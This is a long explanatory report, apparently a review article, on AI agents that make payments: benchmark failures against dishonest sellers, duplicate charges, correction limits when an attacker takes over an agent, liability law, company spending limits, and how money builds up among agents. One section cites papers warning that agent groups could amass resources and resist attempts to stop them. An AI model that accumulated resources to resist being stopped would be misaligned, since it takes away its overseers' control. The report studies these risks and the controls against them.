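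Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did best on the payment tasks, each passing 79 of 80 with no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Luna scored lowest, passing 36 tasks, including 2 of the 26 with dishonest sellers. A principal who chooses a better model can therefore avoid many of these losses, which a spending limit alone would not prevent.

### The costs that the budget left out

The research questions used live data and had no simulated sellers. An agent might have to explain why the odds of an interest rate cut had moved, or find an investment that met certain conditions. Each question came with a budget for buying data, which didn't cover the cost of running the language model.

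Inference made up between 58.4% and 99.9% of research spending, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of 0.68 cents per question on data and $2.20 on inference, over 300 times as much, so even a data budget of zero would hardly have changed what its client paid. Principals who want to limit the total cost of a task need a limit that includes inference, such as the ones Khan tested.

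Two models that spent the same amount on data also got very different results. On a question about a high-yield investment, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each bought three web searches and spent the full 3-cent budget. Sol scored 100 out of 100, while Luna wrongly reported that nothing met the conditions and scored zero.

Chen and colleagues combine both kinds of task in an estimate of waste. A failed payment task counts as wasted in full, while a research answer that scores 80 out of 100 counts as 20% wasted. If C is what a run cost and u is the wasted fraction, the wasted share for each kind of task is

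r = Σ(C × u) / Σ C.

The estimate of waste per $100 assumes that a client spends half the money on payment tasks and half on research tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted 2.7% of the money on payment tasks and 39.2% on research tasks, so its estimate is 50 × 0.027 + 50 × 0.392, or about $21. This was the lowest of the 12 models, and GPT-6 Luna's was the highest, at $70.80.

These figures include more than money lost to dishonest sellers. Nearly all of Fable's $21 is inference for research answers that earned only partial credit, and a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent can make the whole cost of a run count as wasted. The counts of repeated payments and inflated prices are more useful for designing limits.

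The benchmark has other weaknesses. The budgets were a few cents, and agents might behave differently with $500. Each configuration attempted each task only once, and the simulated sellers shared one receiving wallet. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the 12 models tested, initially scored the research answers, and the researchers then reviewed every score by hand. The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that all the models ran through.

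### When honest prices move

In Agent Money Benchmark, an agent could recognise an inflated price by comparing the quote with the seller's list. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) found that inflated prices are much harder to recognise when honest prices vary. Srivastava and Paul built simulated x402 traffic from records of 1,068 real settlements and 1,647 services, then added 20 kinds of fraud and misuse. In six of these, the seller's identity is genuine but it takes more than it should.

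In the simulated traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the original quote, and 4.8% cost over 45% more. The dishonest sellers charged between 15% and 70% extra, so a check strict enough to catch most of them would also refuse many honest purchases. When Srivastava and Paul set their software to flag no more than about a tenth of honest activity, it caught 3% of the overcharging. They estimate that it would have to refuse roughly a fifth of honest purchases to do much better.

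The software did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds. Payment data can't reveal one of the eight, in which the buyer pays for the full service but receives a cheaper version.

Duplicate payments were much easier to find. They often happen by accident, when a payment seems to fail and the agent tries again without telling the seller that it is the same order. Of every 1,000 settlements in the simulation, about 203 failed. Agents retried 142 of these, and about 92 ended in a double payment. The software flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent accidentally paid twice, because each request had an identifier for what the agent was trying to buy. Without that identifier, the software could not distinguish two payments for one report from payments for two reports.

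Each kind of fraud was tested in about 30 sessions, so the results for individual kinds have a margin of error of around 19 percentage points. Over 80% of the real payments on which the simulation is based came from a single agent. The researchers work for Gordon AI and wrote both the attacks and the software that looks for them, though the mostly poor results suggest that they didn't make the test easy.

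### Four payouts and one correction

A principal can also lose money because a plan changes after the agent has received its authority. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and proves which limit does best.

Suppose an agent has to make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units from an account that holds 24 units. The service that executes the payments allows four in total. Before leaving the agent unattended, the payer approves two recipients for each payout, the original and one alternative. The payer also allows at most one correction, meaning a switch to the alternative. Later, the payer decides to redirect the 12-unit payout, but the payments are due before the service can verify this decision. The service therefore still accepts a valid request for any of the eight approved payments, and an attacker has taken control of the agent.

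The payer could have limited corrections in two ways:

| Limit on corrections | Why the limit has this size | Worst case | Units sent wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 12 units in total | A smaller cap would block a correction to the largest payout | 12 to the old recipient, and all three payouts of 4 to their alternatives | 24 |
| At most one correction | The payer approved one | 12 to the old recipient, and one payout of 4 to its alternative | 16 |

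The 12-unit limit fails because it allows either one large correction or three small ones, and the payer approved only the large one. Limiting the number of corrections matches what the payer approved and reduces the possible loss by a third.

No other rule could keep misdirected payments below 16 units with the same information. If the payer had instead redirected the first of the 4-unit payouts, the correct payments would be 12 units to the original recipient, 4 to the alternative recipient, and 4 to each of the other two original recipients. The service has to allow these payments because they follow an approved plan. But if the payer actually redirected the 12-unit payout, the same four requests send 12 + 4 = 16 units to the wrong people. The service receives identical requests in both cases, so it can't accept them in one and refuse them in the other.

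The result extends to any number of payouts n and any number of permitted corrections q. If a correction changes only the recipient, a limit on the number leaves at risk the sum of the 2q largest payouts: q that should have changed and didn't, and q that changed and shouldn't have. The tightest workable limit on the amount can never do better. The largest possible improvement from counting corrections is

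(n − 2q) / (2(n − q)).

With four payouts and one correction, this is 2/6, or a third. The example of 12, 4, 4 and 4 reaches exactly a third, so it is the most favourable case for a batch of this size. If all the payouts are equal, or if the payer allows corrections to at least half of them, the two limits leave the same amount at risk.

The improvement was smaller on other data. Zheng and colleagues took amounts from a simulator of bank transactions, grouped them into batches of 16 to 64, and allowed corrections for a quarter of the payments. Counting corrections reduced the worst-case loss by 16.2% to 16.9%. On a second set of amounts, from test scenarios for payments, the reduction was 10.1% to 12.5%. When they kept that set's original sequences and allowed one correction, the reduction was 2.7%. They also tried both limits in MetaMask's delegation contracts with eight payments and two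 corrections. Both let every approved plan go through, and the limit on the number of corrections reduced the worst-case loss by 13.7%.

The proof assumes that someone trustworthy lists the alternatives in advance, that every payment passes through one service with a shared, accurate count, and that the payments are due before that service can determine which plan is current. "At risk" means the amount that could go to the wrong recipients, before any refunds. The proof includes no estimate of how often attackers take over agents. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary, correctly configured limit on the number of corrections does as well as their software, so their contribution is the proof that such a limit is the best available.

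### Waiting for verification

The best way to address the problem of the four payouts is to delay them until the service has verified the payer's decision. If all four can wait, no money goes to the wrong recipient. Often only some can. Suppose the three 4-unit payouts are due now, but the 12-unit payout can wait. An attacker can then misdirect at most two payouts, or 8 units, whether the limit applies to the number of corrections or their amount. This is half of what an attacker could misdirect under the better limit without the delay.

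Such gaps between a decision and its enforcement also occur without AI. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which replaced a cheque but didn't stop the original before someone cashed it. The university paid $544 twice and never recovered the money.

Verifying the seller's work before paying would also help with missing or poor results, but few systems can do it well. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for commerce between agents. Seven met their criterion for preventing the acceptance of bad work only in part or under extra assumptions, and five didn't meet it at all. Some purchases are easier to verify than others. Software can check that a list is in alphabetical order, but judging a market report takes another person or model, and either may be wrong.

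### Receipts, prices and human review

Chen and colleagues recommend that agents check receipts and prices before each payment. Their results suggest this check should run in ordinary software, since models from the same company differed so much in whether they noticed a repeated charge. The software needs a record of what the agent has bought, not just how much it has spent. In the valuation task, software with that record would have found the earlier receipt for the sheet of figures and refused the second charge, even though Sonnet still had almost half its budget left.

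A receipt check would probably stop most duplicate payments with little harm to honest purchases. Price checks are less dependable, but they work well if the seller publishes fixed prices or commits to a quote. Srivastava and Paul expect overcharging to become easier to detect in systems that tie each quote to a particular order, because software could then compare the two. AP2's seller-signed orders should help in the same way. If prices change freely, the buyer needs an outside reference, such as what the seller charges other buyers.

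Extra rules help only if the system combines them correctly. In AESP, Wang's protocol for cryptocurrency payments, a principal can require human review of an agent's first payment under a policy. But if an agent has several policies, the protocol approves a payment that any one of them permits. Suppose an existing policy lets the agent pay a supplier up to $100, and the principal adds a stricter one with a $20 limit and first-payment review. The agent can still make an $80 payment without review under the old policy. To prevent this, the principal has to replace the old policy.

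Zhang and colleagues would let an agent's past behaviour affect its limits, so that a system tightens or withdraws the agent's permissions when its spending pattern changes. This could catch sequences of payments that no fixed rule covers. It would also flag some agents that are only doing something new, and someone would have to review them.

Having a person review each suspicious payment costs too much when payments are very small. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was 0.7 cents, so a review that costs $1 would cost 143 times as much as the payment. In their test, the whole system cost $138 to run and protected $18 of payments. Reviewing individual payments starts to make sense when the median payment is around 5 cents, and above 50 cents the costs look like those of ordinary fraud prevention. A company whose agents book hotels can afford to have someone check each suspicious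 payment. A company whose agents buy data for fractions of a cent would do better to have software refuse duplicates and a person examine an agent only after several warnings.

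## Who sets the limits, and who pays when a purchase within them is wrong?

A shopper who gives an agent a $500 limit may find that it can spend only $200, because the shop has a limit of its own. The bank, the wallet company and the agent's provider may have limits too, and a payment has to satisfy all of them. If the limits on one purchase are L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, the most the agent can spend is

min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ).

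Any one of these companies can therefore lower an agent's effective spending limit without the others' agreement. Raising it is harder, because whoever set the lowest limit has to raise that one, and then the next lowest applies.

| Who | Power over limits | Gain from a higher limit | Risk from a higher limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | Chooses the amount, revokes access | Fewer interruptions | A larger loss from one mistake |
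| Employer | Creates the agent's card and sets its limits | Less purchasing work for staff | Purchases that nobody approved |
| Card issuer | Sets the credit limit, blocks agents | Fees on more purchases | Fraud losses and disputes |
| Card network | Enforces instructions, writes dispute rules | Fees on more payments | More disputes to settle |
| Agent's provider | Sets defaults, requires approval | More use, sometimes a commission | Complaints and legal claims |
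| Merchant | Admits, caps or blocks agents | More sales | Returns and less direct contact with customers |
| Lawmakers and regulators | Require authentication, allocate losses | More convenience for the public | Consumers who lose money |

An agent that signs up for paid online services through Stripe can by default spend at most $100 a month with each provider, according to sysdesign-wiki, which quotes Cloudflare. The user can raise that limit, but the agent can't. There is no overall limit across providers. Stripe also lets developers set their own caps, such as a low one for an AI model provider and a higher one for hosting.

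Employers also set limits. Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate now offer corporate cards for agents that pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). But employers approve more than an amount. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier, it stays under the limit but exceeds its authority.

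### Muse and Stripe's credit limits

The clearest reported increase in limits involves Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States and Canada in September 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that shopping was its most common use and that the average purchase was over $200. Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise "credit limits" in the first week because volumes were higher than anyone expected.

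He didn't give the amounts, and Stripe declined to comment. His mention of volumes suggests that the limit applied to Muse's purchases as a whole, not to what one user lets an agent spend. The increase probably didn't loosen control over individual purchases, because at shops that don't accept Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, Stripe gives Muse a single-use card restricted to the purchase the user approved.

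Meta has a reason to want larger purchases, since it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. The fee could also affect which shop Muse recommends. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and disclosure, two duties the law imposes on human agents.

### October 2026: a retailer, several banks and a processor

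On 21 October, Walmart announced that customers would be able to register each AI agent they use as a separate Agent Profile in their Walmart account. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced these profiles along with new terms for AI agents and a gateway that connects agents to Walmart's systems. A customer can approve every order or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reported that Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card.

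EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that purchases require approval by default and that Walmart may ask for another confirmation even when an order is within the limit. Agents can't see card details or change the payment method. Customers can revoke an agent's access at any time, and Walmart can block agents that break its rules, as KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* also reported. None of these three news reports specifies whether a $100 limit applies to each order or to a running total.

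Large American banks were blocking outside AI agents from operating inside customers' accounts and making transactions, according to two people familiar with the blocking cited in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Some customers had given agents their login and password. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Morgan Stanley blocks them too, and Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) adds Bank of America and Citi.

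The banks also have reasons besides fraud for blocking agents. Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said it blocks agents because it wants control over "authentication and the experience", though it doesn't have to block many. In November, JPMorgan began blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Customers who want an agent to shop may therefore have to use delegated credentials.

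FIS, which processes payments for banks, wants each agent to have its own virtual card with a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and automatic expiry. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, describes this as a deliberate attempt to add friction and calls FIS the first major processor to advocate such cards publicly. These details come from a small news site rather than from FIS, and the claim that FIS was first is doubtful, since Stripe launched cards for agents in April. FIS executive Troy Mann has, however, raised the underlying problem on the record. He said in PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026) that the next questions were who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank could prove it.

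### A $5,000 holiday on the wrong weekend

A customer may be unhappy with a purchase even when the bank can prove that the customer authorised it. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every seller supplied what the agent ordered.

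Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, writes that card disputes may offer remedies but don't clearly establish who bears a loss caused by an agent's judgement. Card disputes mainly cover payments the customer never authorised and sellers who didn't deliver what they promised. Applied to the holiday, they would probably work like this:

| What went wrong | The family's claim |
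| --- | --- |
| A thief used the agent's card | Strong, because the family didn't authorise the payment |
| The hotel had no room on arrival | Strong, because the hotel didn't deliver |
| The airline's agent misdescribed the fare | Possible, if the family can show what the airline's agent offered |
| The agent chose the wrong weekend | Weak, because the airline sold what the agent ordered |
| The agent chose a hotel far from the beach | Weak, if the hotel gave its location correctly |

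The third claim has some support. As Cross mentions, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot had acted independently. An airline would therefore struggle to deny responsibility for an offer its agent made. The ruling doesn't help with the first booking error, because the family's own agent made it.

Cross writes that merchants currently bear the cost of disputed agent purchases by default, under card network rules written for human buyers. This fits cases where the customer says the payment was unauthorised, but a merchant has a much better defence if the customer admits to sending the agent.

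### What American and European law covers

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. A customer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50. But if the customer gave someone the card or password, the rule generally treats that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A banking source told Dunya News that the same applies to agents. The rule was written for people, so a court might have to decide how it applies to software. Until then, a customer who wants to stop an agent is safer telling both the bank and the agent's provider.

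For credit cards, Regulation Z limits the customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It also lets customers dispute charges for goods or services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Neither protection clearly covers flights that the agent chose badly.

The family might instead argue that the bookings don't bind them. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) examines whether a contract holds when an agent fills gaps in its instructions and exceeds its authority. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. So the lack of human review wouldn't by itself free the family from the bookings.

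The European Union's second Payment Services Directive usually requires customers to authenticate an online payment with two independent kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The bank has to link that authentication to a specific amount and payee. This suits a customer who approves a basket, but not a family that approves "up to $5,000 of travel" before anyone has chosen an airline. There are exceptions for some payments under €30 and for payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement.

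The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer loses at most €50 unless they were grossly negligent or dishonest. This refund rule does not cover authorised payments made by mistake. EU shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but not flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates.

The European Commission proposed a revision of the payment rules in 2023, and the Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The Commission's proposal would let customers claim back payments that merchants initiate within eight weeks without giving a reason, as they already can with direct debits. If an agent's purchases counted as merchant-initiated, the family could recover its money, and the airline and the hotel would bear the loss.

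Two measures address AI agents more directly, but neither decides who pays when an agent makes a wrong purchase within its spending limits. Singapore's financial regulator published final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Cross reports that banks with payment agents will have to list them in an inventory and assess their risks. In the United States, Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act the same month, which would make developers and operators liable for hacking damage their agents cause.

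### What the contracts say

Without a specific rule, who pays for a wrong purchase depends largely on the terms customers accept. Target's terms treat purchases by an agent as "authorized by you", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Target’s new AI policy delivers a blow to shoppers*. Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as the customer intends, and expects customers to review what the agent does, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant*. Customers can still return items under Target's usual policy.

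Walmart also accepts returns when an agent doesn't act as intended. Link offers Muse users free returns and covers lost or damaged items on eligible purchases, according to PPC Land. These policies help much more with a shirt in the wrong size than with a nonrefundable flight.

Customers probably can't recover much from the AI company either. Reworked found that major providers of AI to businesses don't guarantee the accuracy of outputs and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If a consumer service that costs $20 a month used the same cap, the family could recover at most $240 of its $5,000.

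Wagman would decide in advance who bears the loss, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When card companies introduced chip cards, they similarly made whichever party hadn't adopted the chip liable for certain counterfeit fraud. In the holiday example, this test would probably make the agent's provider bear the loss for the wrong weekend, because its software could have compared the flight dates with the request. If the family never gave any dates, they should bear the loss themselves.

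Drawing that distinction requires a record of the instruction. Fortune (2026) describes a system in which the agent's provider keeps the instruction and the approved rule, while the retailer records the decision under the same task reference. A signed mandate helps, but Wagman points out that a signature can't prove the agent understood what the user wanted. She also doubts that the companies now writing the protocols will settle who is liable, because each would prefer that another company bear the loss.

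### Should a person approve every purchase?

ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve each purchase, but Wagman thinks this safeguard "will not last, and it shouldn't". She calls an agent that needs approval every time "a faster checkout button". Some customers seem ready to stop approving every purchase. In Walmart research reported by EMARKETER, 47% of consumers would trust an agent to choose and buy household essentials within a set budget, and 38% would for food and groceries. Hill writes in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe's Link will let people set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without further approval.

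As long as users are likely to bear the loss from an agent's errors, it makes sense for them to have final approval over its purchases. In Agent Money Benchmark, agents failed about a third of the payment tasks with dishonest sellers. Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* describes the division of liability among developers, platforms and users as unresolved. Companies also use such checks with their own staff. In a survey that PYMNTS reported, 57% of finance chiefs require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments.

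Approving a purchase takes the user's time and can also weaken a later complaint. A family that taps "approve" on a booking for the wrong weekend has missed the error and made it harder to dispute. To help users catch such errors, the approval screen would need to show the dates and refund terms as prominently as the price.

Wagman is more convincing about where products are heading than about what users should do now. She wants agents to act alone, but she also wants liability rules that don't yet exist. Her example of a useful instruction, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", suggests a better rule than requiring approval for every purchase or for none. An agent could buy a $180 jacket alone if the shop takes returns, but ask before buying a nonrefundable $90 ticket.

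### Are limits mostly going up?

Where companies allow agents, the pressure is mainly to raise spending limits. Meta and Stripe raised Muse's credit limits within a week, Stripe lets developers set higher caps, and Link and OpenAI both expect to move from approving individual purchases to approving budgets. The companies making these changes also tend to earn more when agents buy more. Mastercard argues that earlier payment methods became accepted once they offered visible limits, revocation and recourse, so better refund rules might lead to even higher limits.

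The evidence is thin, though. Only the Muse case is a reported increase in an existing limit, and nobody has published the amount. The other changes are options that users may ignore or plans that companies may drop. Those who want to restrict agents mostly block them altogether rather than lower their limits, and because the lowest limit applies, a single block is enough to stop a purchase. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September, so the higher credit limits didn't help Muse users who wanted to shop there.

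## Can spending limits cap the value that builds up among agents?

The spending limits that payment companies have already built mostly can't keep agents from accumulating wealth, and in some cases they increase it. When agents only buy things, their principals mainly worry about how much money leaves the account. If agents also sell, to people and to one another, money can collect in their wallets, and some researchers worry about what a group of agents could do with a large share of the world's resources.

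### Why anyone would want a cap

Much of the reasoning comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. They describe an agent economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. If permeability is high, a crisis in the agent economy could set off one in the human economy, which the researchers call contagion. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that they link to automated trading.

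Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reacts, so the researchers want guardrails in place first. Good guardrails could make an agent economy that is open to the human economy relatively closed to it. One option is to give agents their own currency, with rules and perhaps human oversight for exchanging it for ordinary money. This would partly shield people's savings from the effects of rapid trading by agents. Sealing off the agent economy completely would make it useless, because agents could not buy from people or sell to them.

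Permeability is hard to set on purpose because it results from the choices of many people and companies. For example, one wallet company can restrict its customers while a rival does not.

If agents hold $10,000 between them, a crash can wipe out at most that much of their money, although unpaid debts could spread the damage further. *Virtual Agent Economies* also warns of a feedback loop in which wealthy owners buy more capable agents, earn more through them, and pull further ahead.

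*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) raises the more drastic possibility that agents with complementary skills could together reach artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task people routinely do. The group could then outcompete the rest of the market and use its resources to resist attempts to stop it. The paper therefore recommends measures, including taxes on excessive accumulation, to keep any agent, owner or group from amassing outsized power and computing capacity.

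Neither paper proposes payment limits as a way to cap agents' wealth. The nearest idea in *Virtual Agent Economies* is a limit on exchanging community currencies, local money meant to keep the benefits of trade within a community. If people can exchange such a currency for other money at all, the exchange could stay "at a fairly low limit". This would restrict conversion between currencies, not how much an agent spends.

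### What a spending limit does to a balance

For one agent over one day,

new balance = old balance + funding + earnings − spending.

Funding comes from the principal and earnings from customers. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a cryptocurrency for agents, uses almost the same equation, with revenue and operating costs but no separate term for funding.

Adding up all the agents removes the payments between them, because each one is spending for the buyer and earnings for the seller. If H is what all the agents hold together, then

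new H = old H + funding + earnings from people − spending outside the agent economy.

A limit on outside spending restricts the only term that reduces H. If the agents together can spend at most L outside in a day, then

new H ≥ old H + funding + earnings from people − L.

The spending limit sets a minimum for what the agents hold at the end of the day, but capping that value would require a maximum.

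Suppose 100 agents each earn $60 a day from human customers and may spend up to $50 a day outside the agent economy. Even if every agent spends the full $50, each keeps $10 a day, so together they hold $30,000 after 30 days. Without the limit, they could have spent everything they earned. Lowering the limit to $20 would leave them with at least $4,000 a day, or $120,000 after 30 days.

Spending limits in existing products could cause money to build up in an agent's wallet. Under Circle's default limit of 100 USDC a month, an agent that earned $60 a day would earn $1,800 in 30 days and still hold at least $1,700 of it, unless the user raised the limit.

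Trade between agents can make even more value build up, because an ordinary spending limit applies to any payment, whoever receives it. If each of the 100 agents used $20 of its $50 allowance to buy from other agents, only $30 per agent would leave the agent economy. The total would then grow by $3,000 a day instead of $1,000.

A spending limit can slow contagion in a panic. These 100 agents could move at most $5,000 a day out of the agent economy, which would give people time to react. But the limit can also leave more money exposed to contagion, because the amount waiting to leave grows for as long as the limit stays in place. After 30 days, the agents would need six days to get their $30,000 out, even if they earned nothing more.

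When agents sell nothing to people, a spending limit does restrict their funding, so it limits how fast their combined holdings can grow, but it does not cap the total. Suppose 100 such agents may each draw $50 a day from a principal's card. If they draw the full amount and spend it only with one another, they hold $150,000 after 30 days and $300,000 after 60.

Both calculations assume that an agent keeps what it earns in its own wallet. If the money from its sales goes straight to its principal's bank account, that money leaves the agent economy at once.

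### The other controls after 30 days

The table below applies each of the main controls to the same two groups of agents. The selling agents each earn $60 a day and spend as much as they can outside the group. The other agents get money only from their principals, take as much as they can, and spend it only with one another. Only agents with prefunded wallets start with any money.

| Control on each agent | What 100 selling agents hold | What 100 agents funded by principals hold |
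| --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction ceiling of $50 | Nothing, if they split larger purchases | No maximum, since they can draw money repeatedly |
| Period limit of $50 a day | $30,000, growing by $1,000 a day | $150,000, growing by $5,000 a day |
| Total budget of $500 | $130,000, growing by $6,000 a day | $50,000, until the principals approve new budgets |
| $50 a day, with expiry or revocation after ten days | $130,000, growing by $6,000 a day | $50,000, until the principals issue new credentials |
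| Wallet prefunded with $100, no refills | Nothing, if they spend all they receive | $10,000 |
| Balance cap of $100 | At most $10,000 | At most $10,000 |

The $130,000 builds up even with a total budget and revocation, which are among the strictest controls a principal has. Each selling agent earns $1,800 in 30 days but can spend only $500 of it, so $1,300 stays in its wallet. Revoking an agent's permission to pay doesn't stop customers from paying the agent. To stop the accumulation, a principal also has to end the agent's sales or take the money out. TON's agentic wallets let the owner withdraw funds as well as disable the agent's key.

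A prefunded wallet doesn't even restrict funding if it refills automatically. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent's wallet that charged its owner's card another $1,000 whenever it was empty.

Limits that depend on an agent's reliability don't restrict earnings either. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes giving each agent a ceiling set by its lowest result on three kinds of test. Results count for less as they age, so an agent that doesn't retake the tests gradually loses its permissions. Baxi proves that the penalties an agent could owe on its current contracts never exceed its ceiling, but the proof doesn't cover what the agent has already earned. An agent with a $100 ceiling could complete ten contracts a day, each with a $10 penalty for failure and a $10 reward for success. It would gain up to $100 a day and never owe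 more than $100 in penalties.

### Experiments with agents that hold money

The sums above assume that agents spend whatever they can, but in the closest experiment to these cases, they spent much less. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, ran businesses and bought food. Money could enter or leave only through two outside accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. The recorded total matched the sum of the agents' balances in every simulated hour.

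In one set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 Nepalese rupees from the government. After 311 simulated hours, or about 13 days, they still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees since the payment, compared with 1,896 for the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. A spending limit of 3,000 rupees for the whole period wouldn't have constrained the average agent, and the agents would still have kept nearly all of the grant.

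Money from sales also accumulated with the businesses and their owners. When Regmi and colleagues compared runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many, business revenue was 4.62 times higher in the runs with more tourists, but wages barely differed.

These agents may be unusually reluctant to spend. They could set prices but changed only about 0.3% of them. Replacing the language model changed every outcome the researchers measured, so agents using another model might spend more eagerly. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that agents will spend money just because a limit allows it.

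A second experiment shows how far wealth can shift among agents while the total stays the same. In Qian (2026), *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, three agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for 40 rounds. Each received a report of the same random bit (0 or 1). One agent's report was always right, another's was right 90% of the time, and the third's was right 75% of the time. The winners of each round shared the pool of bets. In at least four of the five markets, the best-informed agent ended up with at least 99.9% of the money.

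The theory that Qian tested predicts a gap this large. Information is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and the two better-informed agents received 0.693 and 0.368 nats per round. The logarithm of the ratio between their wealth should grow by the difference, 0.325, in each round. If they start out equal, after 40 rounds the ratio should be around

e^(40 × 0.325) = e^13 ≈ 440,000.

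A cap on each agent's balance would have made a difference here, but a cap on the total would not, because the total never changed. If each agent had started with $100 and could hold no more than $150, the winner could have kept at most half of the $300. The game exaggerates the danger because one agent could gain only what another lost, while in ordinary trade both sides can benefit.

Neither experiment capped agents' balances. They show that money can pile up or concentrate among agents without a cap, but not how agents would respond to one.

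### How a balance cap would work

Central banks have planned balance caps to keep the public from moving too much money out of bank deposits. *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting* (2025) describes the planned holding limit for the digital euro, a proposed electronic form of central bank money. With a cap of €3,000, any money received that would push a user's balance over the cap would go automatically to the user's bank account.

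*Self-Balancing Semi-Hierarchical PCNs for CBDCs* (2024), a technical design for such currencies, gives the rule for these transfers. If a wallet holds B, a payment of P arrives and the cap is C, then a payment that would exceed the cap triggers a deposit of

D = max(B + P − C, L),

where L is the smallest deposit the user is willing to make. Suppose an agent's wallet has a $100 cap and holds $90 when a customer pays $30. The excess is $20. If the smallest deposit is $50, the wallet sends $50 to the linked account and ends up with $70.

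In this design, the payment provider sees that the $30 would put the wallet over its cap, so it holds the payment briefly and completes it after the wallet makes its deposit. The seller doesn't lose the sale, as it would if the wallet refused the money. The 100 selling agents would each reach a $100 cap after ten days, and from then on a total of $1,000 a day would go to their principals' bank accounts. The cap limits what the agents control only if they can't draw on those accounts.

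The digital euro's cap is still only a plan, and it is meant for people. Among products for agents, ampersend's automatic sweep comes closest to such a cap. Agent software is more likely to check for too little money than too much. Fireblocks' x402 agent, for instance, can refuse to pay when its balance is too low.

According to *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting*, total holdings under a fixed cap stay broadly stable unless the number of users grows. It is reasonable to rely on this when the users are people, but one person can add 900 agents in an afternoon, so total holdings can grow quickly even if the cap stays the same.

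### What a cap on one balance misses

If a principal has 100 agents with a $100 cap each, adding another 900 raises the most they can hold in total from $10,000 to $100,000. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking an agent's signature proves which key it used but not who its principal is. A wallet provider may therefore be unable to tell that the 1,000 agents have the same principal.

Even one agent can own much more than its balance suggests. Suppose a successful agent has a $100 cap on its main wallet:

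| What the agent has | Value | Counted under the cap? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money in its main wallet | $100 | Yes |
| Money in a wallet from another provider | $100 | No |
| Customers' vouchers that it hasn't cashed | $300 | No |
| A loan to a human business | $200 | No |
| Prepaid computing time | $300 | No |

The agent has $1,000 in total, but only $100 of it counts toward the cap. An agent close to its cap could wait to cash its vouchers from the Machine Payments Protocol, and the provider of its main wallet would have no reason to know they exist.

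Agents may invent such claims without being told to. In experiments reported in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents running on GPT and DeepSeek models competed for limited access to paid work and began to make loans, promise one another access, and trade votes for access. A payment company would see the transfer of a loan but not necessarily the promise to repay it, and trading a vote for access may involve no payment.

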